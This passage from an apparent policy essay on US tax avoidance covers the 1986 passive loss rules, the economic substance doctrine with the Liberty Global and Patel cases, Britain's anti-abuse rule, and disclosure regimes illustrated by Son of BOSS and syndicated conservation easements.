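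Follain, Hendershott and Ling, in *Real Estate and the Tax Reform Act of 1986*, also expected the passive loss rules to have little effect on construction or rents, though they thought the rules would reduce the value of existing partnerships that relied on losses. New projects would have smaller losses because of slower depreciation, lower interest rates and higher rents, and developers could reduce those losses further by borrowing less.

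### Who would still want a shelter?

Under the old law, the building returned 21.88 percent to someone with a 50 percent tax rate and 20.04 percent to someone with a 32 percent rate, so it appealed most to top-rate taxpayers. Under the new law, even without the passive loss rules, it returned 14.17 percent at a 28 percent tax rate and 13.54 percent at the 33 percent rate that included the surcharge, so a higher tax rate now made it less attractive. Samwick concludes that people with high rates would do better with tax-exempt bonds, and that buildings should pass to investors with lower rates.

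Gordon objects that some of Samwick's examples were never shelters in this sense. Even before 1986, equipment bought without a loan returned more to a 32 percent taxpayer than to a 50 percent taxpayer. In Gordon's view, borrowing attracted the top-rate investors. In 1984 high-grade municipal bonds paid 10.15 percent free of tax, and the interest rate on medium-grade corporate bonds was 14.19 percent. Borrowing at the corporate rate cost a 50 percent taxpayer about 7.1 percent after the deduction. If she borrowed against a building instead of selling her municipal bonds to pay for it, she gained about 3 cents a year on each dollar borrowed. A 30 percent taxpayer gained about a fifth of a cent.

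At the same interest rates, a 28 percent taxpayer would have lost slightly on each dollar, so Gordon's figures also support the case for lower tax rates. But he thought the passive loss rules were still useful. The act also restricted the personal deduction for interest other than mortgage interest, and investors could have avoided this restriction by borrowing through a partnership if its losses had remained deductible from their salaries.

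### Overvalued shelters

Samwick concedes that the passive loss rules stopped shelters with inflated prices. The sham note in the table's last row quadruples the depreciation on the equipment, which raises the return from 7.24 to 12.06 percent even with the lower rates and no investment credit. Once the passive loss rules apply, the return is 6.78 percent with or without the note, because the investor cannot use the extra deductions until the year she owes tax on the cancelled debt.

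Like Sims, he thinks a rule against loans from the seller would have achieved this with less harm to genuine businesses. In 1987 Congress also made sellers pay interest on the tax they deferred through instalment sales. According to Sims, this charge would have made most such schemes, including the teakettle, unprofitable.

### What ended the partnership business?

At the time, people commonly credited the passive loss rules with ending the tax shelter boom. Peter Scott, deputy chief counsel of the IRS, said in 1988 that the rules had "pretty much put the final nail in the coffin". The Los Angeles Times likewise dated the end of the boom to the limit on using losses.

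Public sales of limited partnerships had grown for 15 years and reached $13.1 billion in 1986, according to figures that Samwick cites. They fell to $7.6 billion by 1989 and $2.6 billion by 1992. The partnerships' net losses fell from $35.5 billion in 1986 to $3.3 billion in 1992. The timing doesn't separate the effects of the rate cuts and repeals from those of the passive loss rules, because Congress passed them all in one law.

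It also coincided with a property slump. Nelson and Petska describe severe downturns in parts of the country, especially the Sun Belt, and blame them partly on overbuilding that the old tax benefits had encouraged. Few people would have wanted to buy into empty offices under any tax law, so the slump probably accounts for some of the fall in sales. Empty buildings also increase the losses of existing partnerships, yet the losses of limited partnerships in real estate grew by only 4 percent in 1987, after growing by about 30 percent a year earlier in the decade.

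Oil and gas offer a rough way to separate the effect of the passive loss rules from that of the rate cuts, because the rules covered limited partners but exempted most general partners, who got the same rate cuts. From 1986 to 1987, limited partnerships in the industry went from a net loss of $0.3 billion to a profit of $2.3 billion, while the net losses of general partnerships grew from $2.3 billion to $3.6 billion. Nelson and Petska read this as a strong response to the act. The contrast suggests that the passive loss rules affected what investors held, although it covers a single year and losses in the industry fell over the next two.

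A model of returns shows what a careful investor should prefer, not why people actually bought, so it can't settle the dispute. Samwick argues that the passive loss rules could matter much more than his figures suggest only if investors ignored the tax they would owe on selling. But cash flow may also have mattered. Under the old law, the investor in his example building had $528 left over after the first year. Under the new rates and depreciation, she would have had to put in $2,021, and with the passive loss rules as well, $3,750. A dentist might be unable to find that money every year, even if the return over five years were only a percentage point lower.

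Samwick also estimates that the passive loss rules raised little revenue. Taxpayers had to postpone about $20 billion of losses a year. At an average tax rate of 20 percent and an interest rate of 10 percent, a one-year delay is worth $400 million to the government. Gordon replies that such figures are a poor measure of the rules' effect. Investors who expect to be unable to use a loss will avoid it or buy something that produces passive income to offset it, so rules that work well may leave few losses to postpone.

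According to Tax Notes (1991), Congress was worried that taxpayers were losing confidence in the income tax, which may have been another reason for the rules. Samwick found that the top 0.6 percent of taxpayers by income reported about half of all passive losses from 1987 to 1990, so the rules visibly restricted the people who had gained most from the cut in the top rate.

### Tax rates and reported income

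Economists often measure how taxpayers respond to tax rates by the elasticity of taxable income. This is the percentage by which reported income rises when the share of an extra dollar that a taxpayer keeps rises by one percent. The 1986 act raised that share from 50 to 72 cents for top-rate taxpayers, an increase of 44 percent. If the elasticity were 0.5, their reported income would rise by about a fifth.

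Samwick cites work from the early 1990s by Martin Feldstein, Joel Slemrod and others as evidence that high earners respond strongly to tax incentives. But high earners' reported income can change for reasons unrelated to shelters. Many people sold assets in 1986 to use the capital gains exclusion before it ended, which raised their reported income that year. Others had a reason to delay ordinary income until 1988, when the rate would be lower. The act also made the top personal rate lower than the corporate rate, so some businesses reorganised as partnerships or S corporations, whose profits appear on their owners' personal returns. Individuals then reported more income even if nobody had given up a shelter.

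A rate cut can also fail if Congress makes losses easier to produce at the same time. The 1981 act lowered the top rate on investment income from 70 to 50 percent, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Brief Summary of the Conference Agreement on H.R. 4242* (1981). Shelters grew anyway. The same act sped up depreciation and cut the top rate on capital gains to 20 percent, leaving a 30-point gap that investors could exploit by converting ordinary income into capital gains.

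### Rates after 1986

Congress raised the top individual rate to 31 percent in 1990 and 39.6 percent in 1993, and again taxed long-term capital gains at no more than 28 percent. Samwick expected shelters to revive if taxpayers could again convert ordinary income into capital gains. He thought a recovery in the resale market for real estate partnerships, reported in January 1995, might be an early sign.

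With the 1993 rates and the rest of the 1986 law unchanged, a top-rate investor in his building example earns about 15.9 percent without the passive loss rules and 14.3 percent with them. An investor taxed at 28 percent still earns 14.17 percent without the rules and 13.15 percent with them. Top-rate taxpayers were therefore the natural buyers again, even under the passive loss rules. Yet in 1997 tax lawyers still considered the old shelter industry dead. The rules may have deterred investors more than the model implies, or the extra percentage point of return may have been too small to tempt people who had recently lost money on partnerships.

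The view that lower rates stop avoidance fits corporations less well. Their top rate fell from 46 to 34 percent in 1986 and was 35 percent while the corporate shelters of the 1990s spread. Nelson and Petska thought it likely that part of the market for partnership shelters had moved to corporations, which could still use the losses. Samwick doubted that many depreciable assets would move to corporations, because they had lost the investment credit and faster depreciation too. But many of the new corporate shelters relied on mismatches between tax rules, so repealing those tax breaks did not affect them.

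The amounts were also so large that a moderately lower rate would have made little difference. A bank that used a liquidating REIT to avoid tax on $210 million of interest saved $73.5 million at a 35 percent rate and would have saved $58.8 million at 28 percent. If the deal cost $5 million to arrange, it would have been profitable at any tax rate above about 2.4 percent.

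## The case for judging substance: the economic substance doctrine

In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court denied a tax benefit to a shareholder whose paperwork had followed the statute. Her company owned some shares that she wanted for herself. If it had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, the company moved the shares into a new corporation, which passed them to her and did no other business. The law exempted transfers made "in pursuance of a plan of reorganization", and she claimed that exemption.

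The Court agreed that people may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits. But it asked whether what she had done, leaving aside the tax motive, "was the thing which the statute intended", and decided that no real reorganisation had taken place. Over the next 90 years, other courts developed this reasoning into the economic substance doctrine. The U.S. Tax Court recounts this history in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025).

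The doctrine doesn't rule out every deal that saves tax. In *Knetsch* (1960) the Supreme Court refused a deduction for interest because the taxpayer had nothing to gain from the loans except the deduction. In *Frank Lyon* (1978) it allowed an investor to depreciate a building that it had bought and leased back to the seller. The Court found that business and regulatory realities had encouraged the deal, which looked a little like the later SILOs, and that several independent parties had taken part.

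### How the courts divided before 2010

Appeals courts usually considered whether a transaction had real economic effects besides the tax saving and whether the taxpayer had a business purpose, but they disagreed about how to combine the two tests. Some courts, including the Fifth Circuit, required both. Others accepted either a potential profit or a business purpose. A third group, including the Ninth Circuit, weighed various factors without a fixed test.

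Suppose an investor enters a deal only for its tax benefits, but the deal has a realistic chance of making money. Courts that required both a business purpose and a realistic chance of profit would deny her the benefits, while courts that required only one of the two would allow them, so her tax could depend on where she lived.

In *Coltec* (2004), a trial judge on the Court of Federal Claims wrote that using the economic substance doctrine to override "mere compliance with the Code" would violate the separation of powers, since Congress writes the tax code. An appeals court set that decision aside in 2006. But the case helped persuade Congress to put the doctrine into the tax code, according to a law review article quoted in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026).

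### Section 7701(o) and its penalty

Congress did so in 2010. Under section 7701(o), a transaction to which the doctrine is relevant has economic substance only if it meets two conditions:

- it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax; and
- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from federal income tax.

Congress thus chose the stricter of the older tests. For individuals, the two conditions apply only to business and investment transactions, so a family gift does not need a business purpose.

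A taxpayer who fails the test owes the tax plus a penalty of 20 percent of the underpayment, or 40 percent if she did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. She can't avoid the penalty by showing that she relied in good faith on a lawyer's opinion. She also can't reduce it by disclosing the facts later, because the disclosure has to come with the tax return (National Law Review, *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination*, 2025).

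The effect on a planner is easy to calculate. Suppose a scheme saves $100 of tax and costs $10 in fees, and let q be the chance that the IRS finds the scheme and defeats it. Ignoring interest, the expected gain with a 40 percent penalty is

100 − 10 − 140 × q

which is positive as long as q is below about 64 percent. The limit would be 75 percent with a 20 percent penalty and 90 percent with none. The penalty therefore helps, but a company that expects the IRS to examine only one such return in three would still come out ahead.

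For more than a decade the IRS used its new power cautiously. Until 2022, examiners needed an executive's approval to assert the penalty. In November 2025, the Tax Court decided for the first time when the 2010 statute applies.

### Project Soy

Liberty Global, a telecommunications company based in Denver, tested the statute with a plan it called Project Soy. Its advisers had found a gap in the 2017 tax act, which changed how the United States taxes foreign profits. The consulting firm Deloitte helped design the transaction, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit rejects invitation for full-court review of tax-avoidance case* (2026), and the company carried out the sixteenth version of the plan.

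When an American company sells a foreign subsidiary, the law treats its gain as a dividend up to the amount of the subsidiary's past earnings. Since 2017 the company has been able to deduct that dividend. Congress intended the deduction for earnings that were exempt from a new tax on foreign profits, but the new tax fell only on American shareholders who still owned the subsidiary on the last day of its tax year. Liberty Global could gain by giving a subsidiary large earnings on paper and selling it before 31 December.

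1. On 26 December 2018, Telenet Group, a Belgian operating company, reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion. This gave its Belgian holding company a claim against it for the money.
2. The holding company bought a lending business from Telenet Group for $4, so that the lender's loans to Telenet Group counted as the holding company's own.
3. Telenet Group replaced some of its shares with debt and preferred stock and changed its legal form. American tax law had treated it as a mere division of the holding company, and now treated it as a separate corporation. On paper, the holding company had exchanged a business for securities at a large profit. The three steps gave it $4.8 billion of earnings.
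4. On 28 December, a Liberty Global subsidiary sold its 56.6 percent stake in the holding company to Liberty Global's own British parent. The gain was $2.4 billion.

The stake's share of the paper earnings was about $2.7 billion, more than the gain. Liberty Global could therefore call the whole gain a dividend and deduct all of it. It also owed nothing on the paper earnings, because it no longer owned the holding company at the end of the year.

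In 2019 the Treasury Department tried to close this gap with a targeted regulation, which it backdated to the start of 2018. Liberty Global's executives had known it might do this. The company first filed a return that followed the regulation, then amended the return to claim the full deduction and sued for a refund of almost $110 million. In 2022 a district judge, R. Brooke Jackson, held the regulation invalid because the Treasury had not asked for public comments first.

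The government then relied on the economic substance doctrine and won. Liberty Global had admitted that its first three steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose besides tax. Jackson ruled in 2023 that those steps should be ignored, which left the real sale, with a taxable gain of $2.4 billion and no deduction to offset it. In April 2026 the Tenth Circuit upheld his ruling by two votes to one.

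### When the doctrine is "relevant"

Because of its admissions, Liberty Global could argue only that the doctrine was not "relevant" to Project Soy. The statute does not define that word. It directs judges to decide relevance as if the statute had never been passed, but judges before 2010 had not treated relevance as a separate question.

The two judges in the majority considered the doctrine relevant when a taxpayer uses the tax code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. They didn't decide whether judges must settle relevance before turning to the two conditions, because they thought the answer made no difference in this case.

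The Tax Court had decided five months earlier that whether the doctrine is relevant is a separate question. Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, had set up two small insurance companies to insure his own businesses, which deducted the premiums. An insurer of this size could choose to pay tax only on its investment income, so at a 40 percent tax rate, each $1 million of premiums would save $400,000 in tax. Patel's businesses paid his insurers just over $4.5 million in all, while also buying ordinary insurance for $68,000 to $106,000 a year. Much of the money passed through a reinsurance company and back to his insurers within a year.

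The U.S. Tax Court looked for similar transactions in earlier cases and found a 1995 decision about a company that deducted premiums that ended up with its own poorly funded insurer in Bermuda. It concluded that the doctrine was relevant to Patel too, and he then failed both of the doctrine's conditions. His assistant had asked an adviser "what the max is that we can pay into the captive". The court imposed the 40 percent penalty rate for two years, but it could not apply the economic substance penalty for 2013 because the IRS examiner had not properly obtained a supervisor's approval.

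The Tax Court held that judges can still extend the doctrine to new situations, as they could before 2010. Otherwise, a planner could escape it with a new design that didn't closely resemble old transactions. In *Kadau II*, a later case about a small insurer, the taxpayers conceded that the doctrine was relevant, according to the tax law blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026).

Judge Allison Eid, who dissented in *Liberty Global*, proposed a narrower test that would use the doctrine only to interpret words that depend on economic reality, such as "loss", "interest" or "indebtedness". On this view, the shareholder in *Gregory* lost because she had not carried out a "reorganization" in any real sense. But taxpayers can generally choose when to sell their property, even if they choose a date only for its tax effect.

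Eid also pointed out that the government would have taxed the paper earnings if Liberty Global had waited until 31 December to sell, so the government could hardly call the same earnings artificial three days earlier. This is a good argument against calling the earnings artificial, but it doesn't show that the steps had any purpose besides tax. Liberty Global admitted that it would probably not have taken them without the sale planned for step four.

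### What a standard adds

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the legal result in advance, from standards, which leave a judge to apply a general principle afterwards. If a tax is due only from people who own a subsidiary on 31 December, that is a rule, and a planner can be sure of avoiding the tax by selling on 28 December. The economic substance doctrine is a standard, so the planner has to guess how a judge will later see the whole plan, and a small change in the date or the documents may not help.

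A House of Representatives committee gave another reason in 2010, writing that a purely rule-based system cannot prescribe the right result for "every conceivable transaction that might be devised". A standard can apply to a scheme before anyone has written a rule against it. Project Soy supports this argument, since the targeted regulation failed in court but the doctrine still stopped the deduction.

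The Tenth Circuit also refused to uphold an unusual plan just because it used familiar steps. Liberty Global argued that choosing a company's legal form and issuing debt are basic business decisions that Congress had meant to leave alone. The majority replied that if this were a defence, advisers would quickly learn to add such steps to every scheme.

But courts apply a standard slowly. Liberty Global completed Project Soy in December 2018, and the appeal took until April 2026. In August the full Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case; only three of its 12 judges favoured a rehearing. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Latest Tax Updates* (2026) reports that the company plans to go to the Supreme Court. Litigation is also expensive. The Treasury Department calculated in 1999 that the *ACM Partnership* case, over one corporate shelter, had cost the government more than $2 million, and several cases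 about nearly identical shelters were still pending.

### The uncertainty it creates

Critics of the doctrine raise much the same objections as critics of the Treasury's general rule did in 1999. Eid argued that applying it to every transaction would undermine benefits that Congress had granted on purpose, such as clean energy credits that companies can sell to one another. The majority accepted that Congress can reward a transaction with no economic point besides the tax benefit, but found no sign that Congress had meant to reward this one.

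Eid wrote that the majority had given the government a "blank check" to attack any transaction it dislikes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce repeated the phrase when it asked the full court to rehear the case, and argued that Congress had meant the word "relevant" to limit the doctrine. The American Forest & Paper Association objected to strict penalties under a doctrine that courts apply inconsistently, according to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*. The law firm Davis Polk thought the ruling gave no meaningful guidance.

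These groups represent or advise businesses that would pay more tax under a broad doctrine. Liberty Global is also a poor example of an honest company caught by surprise, since it knew that the Treasury planned to close the gap and admitted that its first three steps had no substantial purpose apart from tax. The complaint about inconsistency is stronger. The 2010 statute ended the disagreement over how to combine the two conditions, but courts may now apply different tests for whether the doctrine is relevant. Mondaq's *Court Wins Give IRS Stronger Hand On Economic Substance* notes that even the Tax Court could treat taxpayers differently, because it generally follows the appeals court that would hear each taxpayer's appeal.

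### Profit and purpose as proxies

Judges can't observe economic substance directly, so they often compare the profit expected before tax with the tax saved. A planner can respond by adding some profit. Suppose a scheme saves $10 million of tax and earns nothing. If she puts $40 million of bonds that pay 5 percent into the same partnership, the partnership makes $2 million a year. The deal now shows a profit before tax, even though she could have bought the bonds without the scheme.

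Congress anticipated part of this in section 7701(o), under which a possible profit counts only if its present value is substantial compared with the present value of the tax benefits. Federal Tax Procedure explains that one of the 2010 clarifications was meant to defeat arguments based on remote and unlikely profits. The bonds are harder to deal with because their profit is almost certain.

A judge could ignore the bonds by examining the scheme's other steps separately. In *Liberty Global*, however, the judges had to consider the steps together to see that apparently ordinary decisions formed a tax plan. They looked at Project Soy as a whole to decide whether the doctrine was relevant, but then cancelled only the first three steps and let the government tax the fourth. Judges must therefore choose which steps to group together, and a planner will argue for whichever grouping helps her.

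Taxpayers can also manufacture evidence of purpose. Patel's lawyer wrote a business plan for the first insurance company, but the Tax Court found that Patel had already decided to form the company and that the plan was only a justification. The court could tell because so many emails were about tax, and a more careful client might have left fewer of them.

### A test based on control

Borek and colleagues are wary of relying on profit forecasts alone. Forecasts used in court may look decades ahead, and experts often prepare them years after the deal, when they know which answer their side needs. Suppose a deal costs $2 million today and should bring in $10 million in 20 years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that payment is worth about $3.8 million now, so the deal is profitable. At 10 percent, it is worth about $1.5 million, and the deal loses money.

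For corporate reorganisations, they suggest also asking who controls the assets. A power company that buys the coal mine next door gains control of it, which may be a good reason for the purchase. If the company moves a mine it already owns into a new subsidiary, its control does not change, and it could probably have achieved any business benefit without the subsidiary. They conclude that some reorganisations of this kind lack economic substance.

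They propose adding this to profit tests, because a deal can change who controls an asset and still be worthless apart from its tax benefits. All three had a stake in the argument. Oliver Hart testified for the government in the two cases they discuss, Christopher Borek did research to support his testimony, and Angelo Frattarelli was the government's lead trial lawyer in one of them.

Their test would count against the first three steps of Project Soy, since the holding company controlled Telenet Group throughout. But it would also cast doubt on step four, in which a subsidiary sold its stake to the parent of its own group. The government needed that sale to be real to tax the gain.

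### The British rule

Britain chose a different standard when it adopted a general anti-abuse rule in the Finance Act 2013. HMRC can cancel a tax advantage if the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", given the purpose of the tax provisions and other circumstances. Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test, because a judge who dislikes an arrangement must still uphold it if other people could reasonably defend it.

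HMRC must also ask an independent advisory panel for its opinion before using the rule. Since 2016, taxpayers who lose under it have faced a penalty of 60 percent of the tax advantage. The rule is therefore narrower than the American doctrine but has a heavier penalty. The narrower scope gives ordinary businesses more protection but leaves some contrived schemes to other rules.

### Did the 2010 statute change behaviour?

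Liberty Global and Patel both went ahead with their plans after Congress had enacted the strict penalty. Patel formed his second insurer in 2016, although his nephew, a tax lawyer, had warned him that such companies would probably face more scrutiny. By then the IRS was examining other insurers set up by the same lawyer. The penalty did not deter everyone, but court cases can't show how much avoidance the statute prevented, because they leave out the companies that dropped a plan on their lawyers' advice.

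The recent rulings may have a larger effect than the statute had at first. An official of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which supported Liberty Global in court, expects the IRS to use the doctrine more aggressively, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026). Advisers have started to respond. Two weeks after the appeal ruling, Federico and Marshall (2026) pointed out in *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS' 10th Circ. Win* how much Liberty Global had conceded. Other companies can avoid the same concessions by keeping better records of their business reasons, whether or not those reasons led them to do the deal.

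## The case for disclosure: listed transactions and reporting schemes

A court can deny the benefits of a shelter only after the IRS has found it. The IRS usually has three years from the filing of a return to find the shelter, work out why it fails and assess the tax. Supporters of mandatory disclosure believe many shelters are profitable only because this work takes so long. They want promoters and users to report schemes at the start.

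In *Financial Alchemy*, Wright (2012) describes a client who pays $7 million for a $100 million tax loss. At a 35 percent tax rate, and with the fee deductible, she gains about $30 million if nobody notices. In 2011 the IRS audited about 13 percent of individuals with incomes above $1 million, but only 0.4 percent of the partnerships and similar entities often used for shelters. Wright assumes a 15 percent chance of an audit. At those odds, the client comes out ahead on average unless being caught leaves her more than about $173 million worse off.

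If disclosure raised the taxpayer's chance of being caught from 15 to 70 percent, a potential loss of $13 million would be enough to deter her. The wasted fee and a 40 percent penalty would cost her $21 million, so a penalty that fails to deter her at 15 percent would do so at 70.

Starting early also helps the IRS finish in time. TIGTA's *The Settlement Initiative for Investors in a Variety of Bond and Option* (2006), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, examined 1,958 returns from investors in one shelter. The IRS took an average of 877 days to complete a case after identifying the investor, and some cases were still open when the count ended. At that pace, the IRS would have had to identify an investor within about seven months of filing to finish within three years. The IRS replied that these cases were not typical because it had deliberately delayed them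 to prepare its arguments.

### How the American system works

In February 2000 the Treasury issued temporary rules that required corporations to report certain transactions. A corporation had to report a listed transaction if it expected to save more than $1 million of tax in one year or $2 million over several years, according to Tax Notes' *U.S. IRS Temporary and Proposed Regulations Require Corporations to Disclose Tax Shelters*. Later rules covered individuals too.

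A listed transaction is one that the IRS has publicly identified as tax avoidance, or one that is substantially similar. By January 2001 the list had at least 13 entries, including one scheme that used trusts in Guam and another that used an intermediary to sell a company's assets. IRS (2003) reproduces the list. Taxpayers must also report some transactions that are not on the list. At various times these have included deals that a promoter sells in confidence and deals that come with a refund if the tax benefits fail.

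Users report on a special form and send a copy to an IRS office that analyses shelters. Advisers must also report a listed transaction, and keep a list of clients for the IRS, if they make a statement about its tax effects and earn more than a threshold amount from it (generally $10,000). The IRS can therefore use one promoter's list to identify hundreds of users who reported nothing.

Congress strengthened these duties in 2004. A taxpayer who fails to report can now owe a penalty even if the transaction itself was legal. The IRS can also assess tax on an unreported listed transaction until a year after the taxpayer reports it or an adviser supplies the required information. Suppose an investor hides a listed transaction on a return she files in 2018, and her adviser hands over his client list in June 2026. The IRS then has until June 2027 to assess the tax. TIGTA feared that the extra year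 was too short because the IRS had taken so long over earlier cases.

The IRS was slow to use the new penalties. By January 2009 it had assessed 98 of them, totaling $13.7 million, according to a report by Congress's audit office (GAO 2009).

The "substantially similar" test is meant to stop promoters from escaping a listing by slightly changing a transaction. It covers any transaction that is expected to produce the same or similar kinds of tax consequences and is either factually similar or based on a similar strategy (IRS's *Son of Boss Settlement Initiative FAQs* (2004)). Under the regulations, taxpayers must read the test broadly, in favour of disclosure.

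Such a broad test would be hard to accept in a rule that denied deductions. A mistake under a disclosure rule does less harm to an honest taxpayer, because she only has to file a form and can still claim her deduction. But the form may lead to an audit, and some commenters have complained that the test is too vague and deters legitimate transactions. A taxpayer in doubt can ask the IRS for a ruling or file a protective report.

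### Son of BOSS

The shelter in the inspector general's study, Son of BOSS, descended from the Bond and Option Sales Strategy (BOSS). In BOSS, a client's partnership put $100 into a new foreign company. The company borrowed another $100 and gave the partnership $100 of securities. Because the securities were collateral for the loan, the client valued them at zero under one tax rule, even though everyone expected the company to repay the loan. He then claimed that his shares in the company had become worthless because it no longer held the securities, and deducted a $100 loss.

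In December 1999 the IRS announced that it would disallow these losses. IRS officials told TIGTA that promoters devised Son of BOSS to get round the announcement. However, IRS (2005) dates its marketing from the late 1990s, so some versions may already have been on sale.

Wright gives a simplified example of the version that used options. The client has a $100 million gain from another investment.

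1. He buys options on a company's shares for $100 million and sells nearly identical options for $99.9 million, at a net cost of $100,000.
2. He transfers both positions to a partnership. He claims that the options he bought add $100 million to the basis of his partnership interest, while the ones he sold subtract nothing.
3. He sells the interest for its true value of about $100,000 and claims a loss of $99.9 million.

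At the 20 percent rate on long-term capital gains in 2000, the loss saved him almost $20 million. The second step relied on *Helmer*, a 1975 decision in which the Tax Court treated the obligation on a sold option as too uncertain to reduce a partner's basis.

Another version used a loan with an unusually high interest rate. The lender paid out $3,000, but the contract listed only $2,000 as principal, and the lender recovered the rest through the interest payments. The client put the $3,000 into a partnership, which took over the debt. He subtracted only the $2,000 principal from his basis and claimed the remaining $1,000 as his basis in a partnership interest worth almost nothing.

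The IRS listed both versions on 11 August 2000 in Notice 2000-44, *Tax Avoidance Using Artificially High Basis*. It also disallowed losses from any similar arrangement that artificially overstated the basis of a partnership interest, so a promoter could not get around the notice by replacing the options with another asset.

The notice also warned that some promoters told clients to conceal the shelter by putting it and their real capital gain into the same trust and reporting only the small difference. A client with a $100 million gain and a $99.9 million artificial loss would then show a gain of $100,000, and nothing on his personal return would look unusual. Other clients spread the loss among ordinary items such as the cost of goods sold.

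The IRS first learned of Son of BOSS from audits and a confidential informant. It then investigated 36 promoters to get their client lists, sometimes with the help of the courts. In May 2004, almost four years after the listing, it said it had found at least 500 unreported transactions in the previous 90 days (IRS (2004)). Listing alone had not persuaded everyone to disclose. The promoters' lists were especially important because the 2000 reporting rules had applied to corporations, while most clients for this shelter were wealthy individuals.

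The IRS offered a settlement that month. Investors had to give up the entire loss but could deduct at least part of what they had paid promoters. They owed a penalty of 10 or 20 percent, or none if they had disclosed the shelter under an earlier amnesty. Those who refused faced a 40 percent penalty. By July 2005 more than 1,200 taxpayers had joined and paid over $3.7 billion in tax, interest and penalties, while about 750 had declined or did not qualify (IRS's *Robust Response for Executive Stock Option Initiative* (2005)).

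Wright argues that the settlement terms were so generous that many who settled still profited from the shelter. The inspector general's sample of 41 settlements gives some reason to doubt this. These investors owed $80.7 million in tax, and their interest, penalties and deductible promoters' fees came to $32.4 million, or 40 percent of the tax they had deferred. The deduction for fees reduced that cost, but they would still have needed a high return on the deferred tax over a few years to profit.

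Of 1,103 individuals who took the Son of Boss settlement, 300 missed a filing or payment obligation between 2004 and 2006, according to Financial Advisor, reporting on TIGTA's *Despite the Success Achieved, the Son of Boss Settlement Had Little Impact* (2008). The inspector general found these participants far less likely than the general population to meet their obligations without IRS intervention. The IRS called the report flawed. People who buy abusive shelters may have been less compliant before the settlement, so the comparison can't show how the settlement affected their compliance.

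### The cost of finding out late

The IRS had run out of time to pursue some of the investors who did not settle. The law gave it six years instead of three if a taxpayer had omitted more than a quarter of his gross income. The IRS argued that an inflated basis had the same effect as an omission, because it hides a gain. The Supreme Court had rejected this argument in 1958, but the Treasury adopted it in regulations in 2009 and 2010.

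In *Home Concrete* (2012) the Supreme Court ruled for the taxpayers. About $1 billion was at stake in the pending cases, more than a quarter of what the settlement had brought in by July 2005. The Court did not decide whether the shelter worked, and the government won most of its cases on that question. In 2015 Congress extended the six-year limit to cover overstated basis, too late for these returns.

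It is less clear whether the listing stopped promoters from selling Son of BOSS. The IRS says the shelter was marketed in the late 1990s and 2000, which suggests sales fell soon after the notice. But share prices also began to fall in 2000, and people with smaller capital gains have less need for artificial losses.

Disclosure also does little good if officials leave the underlying rule unclear. Around the same time, promoters sold the contingent deferred swap, in which a client made payments in the first year and received a lump sum in the second. In Wright's example, the client deducts $150 million of payments at once and gets $149.5 million back the next year as a capital gain. The Treasury had promised rules for such lump sums in 1993 but did not set out possible methods until 2001 or propose regulations until 2004. Wright thinks this silence encouraged the shelter.

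### Syndicated conservation easements

A conservation easement is a permanent promise not to develop a piece of land. The owner keeps the land but can give the easement to a land trust or similar body and deduct the value the land loses. If a farm is worth $1 million to a builder and $400,000 as a farm, the deduction is $600,000.

In a syndicated easement, a promoter sells interests in a partnership that owns land. An appraiser puts a very high value on what a developer could have built there, the partnership gives up the right to build it, and the investors share the deduction. Deductions were often at least five times what investors paid, according to Government Executive (2020). At the top tax rate of 39.6 percent in 2016, an investor who paid $100,000 and deducted $500,000 saved $198,000 in tax.

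These deductions had surged before the IRS acted. Looney (2017) estimated their growth up to 2016 from promoters' fundraising filings. In December 2016 the IRS issued Notice 2017-10, which listed those transactions whose promotional material offered investors a deduction of at least 2.5 times their investment.

| Tax year | Deductions from syndicated easements |
|---|---|
| 2016 | about $6 billion |
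| 2017 | $6.8 billion |
| 2018 | $9.2 billion |

The figures come from a letter to two senators (IRS 2020). By these figures, deductions rose by about half in the two years after the listing. The number of individual participants grew from 14,000 in 2017 to 16,900 in 2018, when each took part in almost two deals on average (Tax Notes' *IRS Data Show Increase in Conservation Easement Transactions*). The notice did not shut the market down, though sales might have grown even faster without it.

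One reason may be that the deals were profitable. The Tax Policy Center reports that promoters promised two dollars of tax savings for every dollar invested. An investor who paid $1 would gain $1 if the deduction survived. If the IRS denied the whole deduction and charged a 40 percent penalty, she would repay the $2 and lose $1.80, which is her original dollar plus the 80-cent penalty. Ignoring interest, the deal was a good bet if she thought the chance of denial was below about 36 percent. Reporting the deal made an audit more likely, but she might still have hoped that a court would accept the appraisal.

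The listing did give Congress better information. The Senate Finance Committee's *Finance Committee Releases Report on Conservation Easements* put the deductions from 2010 to 2017 at $26.8 billion, and the Tax Policy Center reports an estimated tax loss of $10.6 billion. In December 2022 Congress capped the deductions. A partnership now generally gets no deduction if the claimed value exceeds 2.5 times its partners' "relevant basis", which is roughly what they have invested in the property. If that basis is $1 million, for example, an easement valued at $2.6 million doesn't qualify. The rule has exceptions for land held for at least three years, family partnerships and historic buildings.

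The cap works without anyone having to prove that an appraisal is false. At a 40 percent tax rate, a deduction of 2.5 times the investment saves exactly what the investor paid. A promoter who stays under the cap can therefore offer investors little profit, at least before state taxes.

Promoters could still avoid the cap by having the partnership donate the land itself. The IRS's *Syndicated Conservation Easement Transactions as Listed Transactions* (2024), the regulation that replaced the 2016 notice, treats such a gift as substantially similar to a listed easement, so participants must report it. The regulation does not cover gifts of art, or land that an individual or an ordinary corporation donates directly, but the IRS said it might list those later.

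### Challenges to the listings

The IRS had issued its listings as notices, without first asking for public comment. Taxpayers and advisers argued that a notice with penalties attached was really a regulation, for which the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a comment period. The regulation aimed at Project Soy failed in court on similar grounds.

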